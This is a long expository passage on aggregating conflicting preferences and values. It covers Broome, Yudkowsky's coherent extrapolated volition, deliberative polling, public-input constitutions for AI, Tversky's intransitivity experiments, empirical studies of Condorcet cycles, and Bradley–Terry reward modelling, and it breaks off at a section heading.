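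Broome believes that vagueness better explains the student's mistake. However we make "better" precise, either the safe route was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous route. So one of his two choices was definitely wrong, though there may be no fact about which. The group's weightings work the same way. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the totals are A 2.1, B 2.8 and C 1.2, so it was a mistake to choose C over B. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the totals are A 1.2, B 1.9 and C 2.2, so it was a mistake to give up C for A.

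Broome shows why a group shouldn't make it a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. A town that foolishly rejects a good flood barrier should still accept a slightly worse one later if the alternative is no barrier. The group can protect itself better by looking ahead. If it knows that A, B and C will all come up, it can consider them together and rule out A from the start. Looking ahead helps less with a majority cycle, because a majority prefers some other option to each one in the cycle.

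## Reforming preferences first, or agreeing on a procedure instead

Utilitarians and pluralists disagree about how much a group can rank, but both usually start from the preferences its members already have. Other philosophers reject this starting point. Some ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder, because they expect people to agree more then. Others give up on a shared ranking and look for terms that people with different values can all accept.

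### Wants that rest on mistakes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his stated preference, but it wouldn't help him.

Ideal-advisor theories generalise this. In the version that the philosopher Peter Railton defended in the 1980s, what is good for Ana is what a fully informed and rational Ana would want her actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed Ana would want for herself. An Ana who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but she could still want the actual Ana to have one.

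Better-informed people will often agree more, but information can also destroy agreement. When Ana and Ben were each 90% sure of winning their legal dispute, they both preferred court to a settlement. If they both learned that Ana would win, she would still prefer court, but Ben would want to settle. Information also doesn't necessarily change what someone ultimately cares about, so a man who hates his neighbour could use it to hurt him more effectively.

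### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. In his proposal, a very powerful AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

Some desires fail the condition about the people we wish to be, and the system drops them altogether. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He claims that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The system would therefore leave out his wish to kill Steve.

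Some predicted wishes deserve less weight than others, for reasons that Yudkowsky sorted under three names:

- Spread is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are.
- Muddle is how far they contradict each other. Someone who would refuse a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't, is muddled about bananas.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today.

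In this proposal, coherence means strong agreement between people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Weighing wishes this way requires comparing their strength across people, so the proposal has the same problem as utilitarianism of finding a common scale.

The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

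A rule that acts only on strong agreement will leave many options unranked, and what it does rank may not even form a partial ordering. Suppose, to simplify, that everyone's wishes count equally, and that the system ranks one option above another when at least eight of ten people do. After reflection, the ten people have these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
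| 6 people | A | B | C |
| 2 people | B | C | A |
| 2 people | C | A | B |

Eight of ten people prefer A to B and eight prefer B to C, so the system ranks A above B and B above C. But only six prefer A to C, so it leaves those two unranked, which violates transitivity. With five options, the same rule can produce a cycle. If two people rank them A, B, C, D, E, two more rank them B, C, D, E, A, and so on, with the top option moving to the bottom each time, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats A, each by eight to two. Requiring strong agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a coherent result, so the proposal also needs reflection to make people's rankings more alike.

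Within days, Yudkowsky began to doubt his rules for coherence. He worried that if changing the system required wide agreement, humanity might be permanently stuck with the programmers' first attempt at defining what people would want. He came to see the extrapolation as only a starting point, used to work out what people want to replace it with.

### Does the result depend on the path?

Two people who start with the same opinions could end up disagreeing because they read different books, or the same books in a different order. If so, there may be no single answer to what a person would want if they knew more and thought longer. The same person might put equality first after one course of reflection and liberty first after another, in which case whoever chose the course would also determine which value came first.

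Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He expected different possible future Freds to design different AI systems, and he thought different ways of defining extrapolation might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He replied that where people's future decisions are unpredictable, the system should leave their options open and wait. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

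He also suggested that the system could survey the possible definitions and see whether one stood out. If several led to satisfactory results, he didn't mind which result humanity got, as long as it was a good place to live. This is reasonable if all the results are good by everyone's standards. But if people who reflect in different ways also end up with different ideas of a good place to live, we can't use that standard to show that the choice of definition doesn't matter.

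Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes another possibility, in which the system considers all the reflective equilibria humanity might reach and does whatever has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which people's principles and particular judgments fit together. If Ana ranks security last however she reflects, the system could act on that and leave liberty and equality unranked.

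This makes the choice of path less arbitrary, but it brings back the aggregation problem inside a single person. If Ana is equally likely to end up with any of Condorcet's three rankings, the majority preferences of her possible future selves form a cycle.

Even if there were only one path, Ana might deny that its result has any authority over her. Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and that a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say. He made an exception for a powerful AI system because he thought that obeying a dangerous wish could amount to murder. But he admitted there was a real possibility that the system would find that 80% of humanity, after reflection, would exclude the other 20%.

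He still refused to build in a bill of rights, because he expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote down to be wrong. He would allow only a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted result and switch the system off. This protects the 20% only if the judge sides with them.

### A weekend of deliberation

Researchers can observe how people's rankings change after a weekend of discussion, though not what people would want after ideal reflection. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again.

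In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues analysed nine of these polls, in which people ranked three to five options on thirteen issues. They wanted to know whether deliberation brings people closer to single-peaked rankings, which fit a single line of options and so can't produce a majority cycle. They measured this by the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. In Condorcet's example this share is two thirds, because persons 1 and 2 have single-peaked rankings along the line A, B, C but person 3 doesn't. If nobody ranks any options equally, the lowest possible share is 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four and 2/15 with five.

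The average rise across the thirteen issues was 0.101, but it depended on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Issues | Options | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with little attention (six on Texas electricity policy, one on sharing tax revenue between towns) | 4 | 0.486 | 0.627 |
| Three with moderate attention (goals for electricity supply in Texas) | 4 or 5 | 0.308 | 0.424 |
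| Three with a lot of attention (the Australian republic, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when people in greater New Haven discussed how their towns should share property-tax revenue. The options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they already had a natural order.

Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues. In the poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, 103 of the 149 people who initially had a single first choice wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, 115 of 224 wanted conservation and 65 wanted wind or solar. First choices had become more divided, but the share of single-peaked rankings had risen from 0.405 to 0.556.

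List and colleagues suggest that people come to agree on what their disagreement is about. If coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive, people who learn this can arrange the three on a line from low cost to clean air, though they may still prefer different points on it. On the ten issues with a usable test of knowledge, the share of people whose rankings fit a common line rose by an average of 0.147 among those who knew more at the end, and by only 0.052 among the rest. This is some evidence against the alternative explanation that participants copied the rankings of politicians they trust.

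That comparison is suggestive, although the better-informed participants may also have differed in other ways. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion made rankings more single-peaked. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. Each half's rankings on tax revenue became more single-peaked largely or entirely while that half was discussing the issue.

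These results support only part of what a defender of idealised preferences needs. All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation, so deliberation did not produce a winner where none had existed, though it changed the winner on eight issues. After deliberation, the highest share on any issue was 0.811, so cycles became less likely but not impossible. The evidence is also narrow, since nine of the issues came from six polls about Texas electricity.

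The questions about electricity goals are the closest to a ranking of values, since participants weighed aims such as low cost, environmental quality and reliable supply. Before deliberation, their rankings of these goals were the furthest from fitting a single line, even after a rough adjustment for the number of options. The rankings moved closer after deliberation, but on two of the three questions most participants' rankings still didn't fit one line. Riker, who thought the will of the people was an illusion, accepted that discussion might give voters a common dimension, but he expected this only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important even if few people have paid attention to it.

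### Agreeing on a statement

A group can also look for a statement that all its members are willing to sign. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that Tessler and colleagues tested in 2024, writes such statements.

People can agree on a statement without agreeing on a ranking. Suppose Condorcet's three voters are ranking liberty, equality and security. All three could sign "a good society needs liberty, equality and security, and should not give up any of them entirely". That would rule out a policy that abolished liberty for the sake of security, but it wouldn't help them choose between two policies that each preserve some of all three. Their rankings would still form a majority cycle.

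They might even sign a statement that puts liberty first, because each would rather have a common policy than none. They would then have agreed to act on a ranking that two of them don't share. Proceduralists think this kind of agreement is often enough.

### Terms for people with different values

Many proceduralists also doubt that preferences deserve so much authority. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) reviews their arguments as they apply to AI. One is that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A woman who has never had a chance to study may not want one, so a method that counts her preferences as they stand could perpetuate the injustice that shaped them. Preferences can also be fleeting or misinformed, and records of people's choices usually leave out their reasons.

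Li reports that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call current methods of training AI systems "preferentist", because these methods are based on the assumption that a system matching people's preferences will also match their values. They would rather give each AI system a specific role and have it follow norms that suit that role. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and doctors accurate diagnosis. Averaging their preferences would blur this difference, but a system could follow principles that both professions accept, such as respecting patients' autonomy and avoiding harm.

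This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. If a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life, respecting her autonomy conflicts with doing her good, and the hospital still has to decide which matters more. But it has to decide this only for medical care, not whether autonomy outweighs welfare in general.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between the preferences, instructions, interests and values that an AI system might follow. If it should follow values, someone has to decide whose. Rawls faced the same question about the state. He thought that reasonable people will always disagree about how to live, so even someone who had found the true morality couldn't expect to convince everyone else by argument. He therefore looked for an "overlapping consensus", a set of principles that people can accept for different reasons. For example, one person may oppose torture because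 human life is sacred, and another because torture causes suffering. Both can accept a ban without ranking the sanctity of life against welfare.

As part of his defense of his own proposal, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda terrorists building a powerful AI system and asked what advice he could give them that they would also want him to follow. Telling them to follow his values wouldn't work, since they would tell him to follow theirs. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and to include everyone in the extrapolation. He hoped this would give people no reason to fight over who builds the system.

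Contractualists, who look for principles that people could reasonably agree to live by, disagree with Yudkowsky about what to settle in advance. Many of them would protect some human rights from the start, because people from many traditions already accept those rights. Yudkowsky would let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide. If 80% of people would exclude the other 20%, rights fixed in advance would protect the minority without a judge, but only if the people who chose those rights chose the correct ones.

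### People also disagree about procedures

One objection is that people disagree about procedures too. Suppose three citizens are choosing between a referendum, a vote in parliament and a panel of experts. If they rank these like the options in Condorcet's example, their preferences form a majority cycle, so voting on which procedure to use raises the same problem again.

The proceduralist can answer that a procedure only has to be acceptable, not the best. All three citizens may prefer any of the three procedures to having no decision. They could then use whichever is already in place, or draw lots. This requires much less than an ordering, because each person only has to decide which procedures she finds acceptable.

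But the choice between acceptable procedures may determine the outcome. When three people ranked the options A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, majority voting chose A and the Borda count chose B. If the five people know this, A's supporters have a reason to call the Borda count unacceptable, and B's supporters have a reason to say the same of majority voting. Rawls avoided this by imagining people who don't know their own position or values, but real citizens usually know both.

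What people accept also depends on what happens if they refuse. As Harman pointed out about moral agreements, the rich and strong can hold out for better terms. A poor person might accept almost any procedure if the alternative is to be left with nothing. Contractualists therefore consider only terms that people would accept as free equals. They have good reason to reject agreements made under pressure, but the claim that people are equals is itself a value judgment that was not established by a vote.

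Proceduralists need people to agree on some values, though not on a complete ranking. People need to think that everyone deserves a say and that losing a fair vote is better than fighting, but they can disagree about almost everything else.

### How AI companies have used public input

Some AI developers have asked the public what rules their systems should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a two-stage method. Developers first gather people's views on Polis, an online platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and turn those views into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. They then train a language model to follow these principles.

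Votes on separate statements show how many people support each one, but not which should prevail when two conflict. Suppose 70% of participants agree that an AI system should respect people's freedom to take risks, and 70% agree that it should discourage people from endangering themselves. At least 40% must accept both. If a user then asks for help planning a dangerous climb, the votes don't show which principle matters more. As in the discursive dilemma, majorities may even approve a contradictory set of statements when every participant's own views are consistent. Whoever writes the constitution has to resolve these conflicts or leave them to the model's training.

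OpenAI started from its Model Spec, a document it had already written to describe how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the company's survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how the models should behave. OpenAI compared their answers with the Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and adopted some changes where they did not.

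A comparison like this is useful because it can reveal rules that many people dislike. But it only tests an existing text, and agreeing with a text doesn't rank it against the alternatives. Most people might find a rule acceptable even if a majority would prefer another rule they were never asked about. OpenAI also decided which changes to adopt, so the public's answers were only advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The public would have more control if the company committed in advance to a rule for turning answers into changes.

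The result also depends on whom a company asks. Li describes a study by Bergman and colleagues (2024) that found differences between the rules discussed by historically disadvantaged groups in the United States and the rules of AI developers. A worldwide sample of 1,000 people would include few members of any such group, so their answers would hardly affect an average. Asking each community separately would make its views easier to see. But Li warns that this could deepen existing inequalities, because some communities are better equipped than others to discuss their values and communicate them to developers.

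## Whether real preferences form cycles

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meeting his conditions can turn every profile of individual preferences into a group ordering, but it doesn't establish how often real groups have profiles that prevent one. It also assumes that each person has an ordering, and psychologists have found cases where that seems to be false.

### Tversky's gambles

Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are a little unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, she picks the brighter one. Otherwise she treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Three invented applicants apply:

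| | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

She prefers X to Y and Y to Z because the scores in each pair are too close to matter, so she decides by experience. But Z's score is 6 points above X's, so she prefers Z to X, and her preferences form a cycle even though her rule looks sensible.

The psychologist Amos Tversky wanted to know whether people really choose like this. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to tempt them:

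| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs looked almost the same, so a person comparing them might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The discs for a and e were clearly different.

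Tversky first tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates. He kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times, and after each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. For six of the eight, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed a cycle. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. By Tversky's statistical test, five of the six cycles were too strong to be accidental.

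One participant later described his method in almost the same terms as the employer's rule. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36. Of their comparisons among three applicants, 31% were cyclic, compared with the 20% he estimated for people with consistent preferences who sometimes vary their choices. When one student saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

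Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all, so it was fair to select participants. But because he selected them, the figure of six out of eight doesn't show how common cycles are among people in general. The cycles also depended on the design of the gambles. When he showed the gambles to 36 new students, 13 met his selection criterion, but only 6 did when he increased the differences between the chances of winning.

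### Changing one's mind

Nobody in the experiment chose the same way every time, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that this amounts to holding a majority vote among a person's choices on different occasions. Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent.

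They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two meeting places. She picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches beside the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays, and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. By distance, her rankings on the three days are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Over the term she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and she chooses B over C and C over A equally often. Her combined choices form a cycle, even though her ranking on each day is consistent.

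Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that a person always has some ordering but that it may change between choices. This still limits what we should observe. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Each preference is missing on only 10% of occasions, so both are present on at least 80%, and on those occasions A must be above C. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, the general rule is

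P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

The adviser just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Tversky's first participant violated it. He chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or 6 times out of 20, but he did so only 3 times. With so few choices, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that six of the eight participants had broken the limits, but only one by a statistically significant amount.

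They also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance, using Tversky's gambles and two new sets, one of which had prizes like film rentals and coffee. That gave 54 sets of choices. Two broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same student.

However, a person whose choices stay within the limits may still lack an ordering. The adviser's choices would look the same if her preferences were cyclic every day, running from A to B to C and back to A on two thirds of days and in the opposite direction on the rest. The reanalysis therefore weakens Tversky's evidence for cycles but provides little evidence against them.

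More recent work partly supports the existence of cycles. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, review four replications of the gambling experiment. For about a quarter of the participants, statistical comparisons with a model that allows cycles gave strong evidence against the hypothesis of changing orderings. A minority of people therefore probably do have cyclic preferences between gambles designed to produce them. This falls far short of showing that ordinary preferences are cyclic, and people usually want to correct a cycle when they notice it.

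### Preference reversals

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found another pattern that looks like a cycle. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $5 and another gives a 10% chance of $45. Many people choose the safer bet but name a higher selling price for the long shot, say $6 against $4. If we take their answers at face value, they value the long shot the same as $6, prefer $6 to $4, value $4 the same as the safer bet, and prefer the safer bet to the long shot.

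In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether such reversals reflect cyclic preferences by adding a third option, a fixed sum between the prices people had given the two bets. If the sum was $5, someone with cyclic preferences would choose the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. Only about a tenth of the reversals followed this pattern. Most people took the $5 instead of the long shot, even though they had just priced the long shot higher. They had overpriced it, probably because naming a sum of money draws attention to the size of the prize.

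Most reversals are therefore not cycles, but they still make people's preferences harder to combine. The same person can rank options one way when choosing between them and another way when putting a number on each, so whoever combines the preferences has to decide which ranking to count.

### Rachels and Temkin on "better than"

Tversky's participants thought their cycles were mistakes. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued in the 1990s that some cycles are not. They think that one outcome can really be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. Their best-known argument concerns pain:

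1. Two years of excruciating pain would be bad, but pain that is very slightly milder and lasts twice as long would be worse.
2. The same is true at every level. Making a pain slightly milder and twice as long always makes it worse.
3. A finite number of such steps leads from excruciating pain to a very mild headache that lasts for an immense time.
4. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache is worse than the two years of excruciating pain.
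5. But the headache is not worse, however long it lasts.

Rachels and Temkin suggest resolving the inconsistency by rejecting transitivity. Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. We compare two pains by their duration when they are almost equally intense, but by their intensity when it differs greatly.

This closely resembles the employer's rule, which ignores small differences in IQ but not large ones, and the main reply relies on that resemblance. In a 2006 discussion of a closely related puzzle, Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued that such step-by-step judgments come from a mental shortcut. We treat the two pains as equally intense because they are similar, and then choose by duration. But the small differences we ignore add up to a large one over a hundred steps. They think a rational person who sees where the shortcut leads will revise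 some of the judgments that came from it.

On one possible scale, a pain of intensity *I* that lasts *t* years has a badness of *I* × *t*/(1 + *t*), so each extra year adds less badness than the one before.

| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 99 | 4 | 79.2 |
| 98 | 8 | 87.1 |
| 97 | 16 | 91.3 |
| 96 | 32 | 93.1 |
| 95 | 64 | 93.5 |
| 94 | 128 | 93.3 |

The first five steps make things worse, as Rachels and Temkin say, but the sixth makes them slightly better. The badness of a headache of intensity 1 never rises above 1, however long it lasts, so the headache is always better than the two years of torture. The ordering is therefore transitive, but it implies that 128 years of pain at intensity 94 is better than 64 years at intensity 95, which hardly anyone would believe if they heard it on its own. The alternative is to give up the fifth claim and accept that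 a long enough headache is worse than torture.

The reply is still more likely to be right than Rachels and Temkin's argument, because we have no experience of pains that last for centuries, and Tversky's experiments show that this way of comparing options can lead people into cycles. But the reply does not show which step in the argument is wrong. If Rachels and Temkin are right, some sets of options have no correct ordering, and an aggregation rule that always produces one will sometimes hide a real cycle.

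### Predictions from random preferences

Theorists long had little data on how often majorities in a group form cycles when every member has an ordering, so they calculated how often it would happen if people's rankings were random. With three options and a very large number of voters, the answer depends on what "random" means.

In the simplest model, each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of A, B and C. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, gives the chance of a cycle as 8.77%. The calculation uses the margins of victory of A over B, B over C, and C over A. There is a cycle if all three are positive or all three are negative. If the margins were independent, that would happen in two of the eight equally likely combinations of signs, or 25% of the time. But no voter can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a voter who adds to two margins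 must subtract from the third. This gives any two margins a correlation of −1/3, which reduces the chance of a cycle to 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 8.77%.

The other standard model makes every possible division of the electorate among the six rankings equally likely. With two options and three voters, each of the four possible results, from 3–0 to 0–3, has a probability of 1/4. A 3–0 vote for A has a probability of only 1/8 in the first model, so the second produces more lopsided electorates. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, treat the possible divisions as points in a five-dimensional solid with a volume of 1/120. The part of the solid in which A beats both its rivals has a volume of 1/384, so A is the Condorcet winner with a probability of 120/384, or 5/16. B and C each have the same probability, which leaves a probability of 1/16, or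 6.25%, that no option beats both rivals and there is a cycle.

The two percentages are useful only as a benchmark for people whose rankings have nothing in common. They don't forecast real votes, because neither model is based on how people actually vote. In the first model, no option has an advantage over another, so with ten million voters every contest is nearly tied, and small chance differences decide the winner. If each voter had even a 51% chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring B to C and A to C, the probability of a cycle would fall towards zero as the electorate grew. Song describes a third model, in which voters' ideal positions follow a bell curve and voters prefer candidates closer to their own position. The probability of a cycle approaches zero in that model too.

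### Cycles in 253 elections

Ordinary ballots record only a first choice, so researchers need surveys to learn how voters rank the other candidates. Deemen (2014) reviewed their findings in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled.

The largest study since then covers 253 elections in 59 countries. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys carried out after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, with an average of about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings. A respondent who gave A a higher rating than B counted as preferring A, equal ratings counted as a tie, and a party without a rating went below those with one.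 They then compared the parties two at a time. (Ratings can't form a cycle for one person, so the method finds cycles only in groups.)

They found no parliamentary election without a Condorcet winner, and one presidential election, Peru's in 2011, in which majority preferences formed a cycle.

A survey might miss a cycle, or show a false one, because of who was sampled. To check this, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from each election's original respondents, allowing the same person to be picked more than once. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle at the top. They also tested whether careless ratings could affect the results by adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, 10,000 times. This made little difference overall, although in four elections more than 5% of the altered data sets had a cycle.

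The Peruvian cycle appeared in only about 26% of the new samples, and it disappeared from all of them when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. Alejandro Toledo was then the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of the samples. This explains why the abstract of their working paper reports no cycles "with only one exception", while the published article reports no *robust* evidence of a cycle in any election. But weights were available for only some of the elections, and in Croatia in 2007 they raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11.4%.

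Close contests didn't lead to cycles either. In Germany in 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Social Democrats beat the Christian Democrats in about a quarter of the new samples. But the Greens lost clearly to the Christian Democrats, so reversing the close result only swapped first and second place. In general, few voters rank centrist parties last. Rankings therefore come close to being single-peaked, the condition that Black showed rules out cycles, even though some voters in every country break the pattern.

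In four elections, parties ranked below the Condorcet winner formed a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella found five cycles among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, or 0.06%. Song obtained a similar result from German surveys in which people rated politicians, with 206 cycles in 181,579 sets of three, or 0.11%, even when he included cycles with ties. Both rates are far below 6.25%. Cycles are rare in national politics but do occur, and earlier researchers found probable ones in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

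### Where winners are missing

Evidence from other kinds of ranking is less reassuring. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) collected thousands of sets of rankings from sources such as sport, music charts and university league tables. Most of the "voters" are not people. In a Formula 1 race, for example, each lap counts as a voter that ranks the drivers by their times. For each source, Boehmer and Schaar created 500 small elections by picking 15 options and 30 votes at random.

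Overall, 86% of these elections had a strict Condorcet winner. The figure was only 37% for rankings of cities, where twelve quality-of-life indicators served as the voters and each ranked 216 cities.

The other 63% include ties as well as cycles. With 30 votes, two cities can easily tie at 15 each, and a single tie keeps a city from being a strict winner even if it beats all the others. In 28% of the city elections, some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city. Those elections must contain a cycle, because if we start with any city and keep moving to one that beats it, we eventually return to a city we have already visited. For all the sources together, only 6% of elections had no unbeaten option.

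The city rankings are relevant to values because an indicator resembles a value more than a voter does. Someone who ranks cities by several indicators, and prefers whichever city does better on most of them, will often end up with a cycle. But this method gives every indicator the same weight and ignores how large the differences are. A person who cared about quality of life would hardly treat a trivial advantage on one indicator as equal to an enormous one on another.

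### Riker's conclusion

Riker thought that cycles and manipulation made the will of the people a meaningless idea. The surveys weaken the part of his case that relies on cycles. In almost every national election that researchers have examined, some party or candidate could have beaten each rival in a head-to-head vote. If "what the majority wants" means the option that would win all of those votes, such an option nearly always exists.

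Riker's point that the result depends on the voting rule holds up much better. In countries with proportional representation, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 61% of elections. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, according to Barbaro and Kurella, Vicente Fox won with the most first choices although he would have lost a head-to-head vote against each of his main rivals, and the Condorcet winner came third. Voters' preferences were coherent in this case, but the result didn't reflect them. That is a reason to change the rule, but Riker needed the stronger claim that there were no coherent preferences to reflect. The Borda count would have done much better, since 93.4% of its winners were also Condorcet winners.

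The surveys also don't contradict McKelvey's theorem. They cover a handful of parties that have survived years of competition, whereas McKelvey considered every possible policy. A party can beat all its existing rivals and still lose to some combination of taxes and spending that no party has proposed. Riker's worry about agenda control therefore still applies to a legislature that can amend a budget in any direction.

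### From parties to values

These findings may not extend to values, which nobody has studied in the way Barbaro and Kurella studied parties. Parties are unusual in that voters, journalists and the parties themselves arrange them from left to right, and Barbaro and Kurella found that people's ratings depend heavily on how far a party is from their own position on that scale. Liberty, equality and security have no such arrangement. In the deliberative polls, people's rankings of goals for electricity supply also fitted a single line badly, although all three questions still had a Condorcet winner.

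An ordering can't contain any cycles, and this is harder to achieve with a long list of options. Nine parties contain 84 different sets of three, while 100 options contain 161,700. If 0.06% of those sets formed cycles, as among the parties, we would expect about 100 cycles. There might still be a Condorcet winner, in which case a group that only had to pick one option could ignore the cycles. They would matter to a group that wanted to rank all 100 options, and to anyone who tried to rank the far larger number of answers an AI system might give to a question.

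## What ordering a reward model learns from human judgements

A reward model gives every response a single score, so it always produces an ordering, no matter how much the people who supplied its training data disagree.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually train reward models as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose between two responses that a language model has written to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give scores that predict these choices.

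The predictions come from the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the scores of two responses, the chance that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* is

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

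To fit the scores, developers calculate a penalty, or loss, for each recorded choice:

log(1 + e^(−(score of the preferred response − score of the other)))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss, which makes the recorded choices as probable as the model allows.

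Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), under ideal conditions the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is its score and β measures how strongly the developers favour high scores. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely and have scores of 0, 0.53 and −0.99. B's probability rises from 33% to 55% if β is 1, and to 93% if β is 5, so a modest difference in scores can have a large effect on what the model writes.

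The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all annotators share one set of scores and that their disagreements are random errors. This may be roughly true when they are checking arithmetic, but it is false when Ana prefers one response because she puts equality first and Ben prefers the other because he puts liberty first. The fitting procedure still returns scores, but they do not estimate anything that Ana and Ben have in common.

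### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

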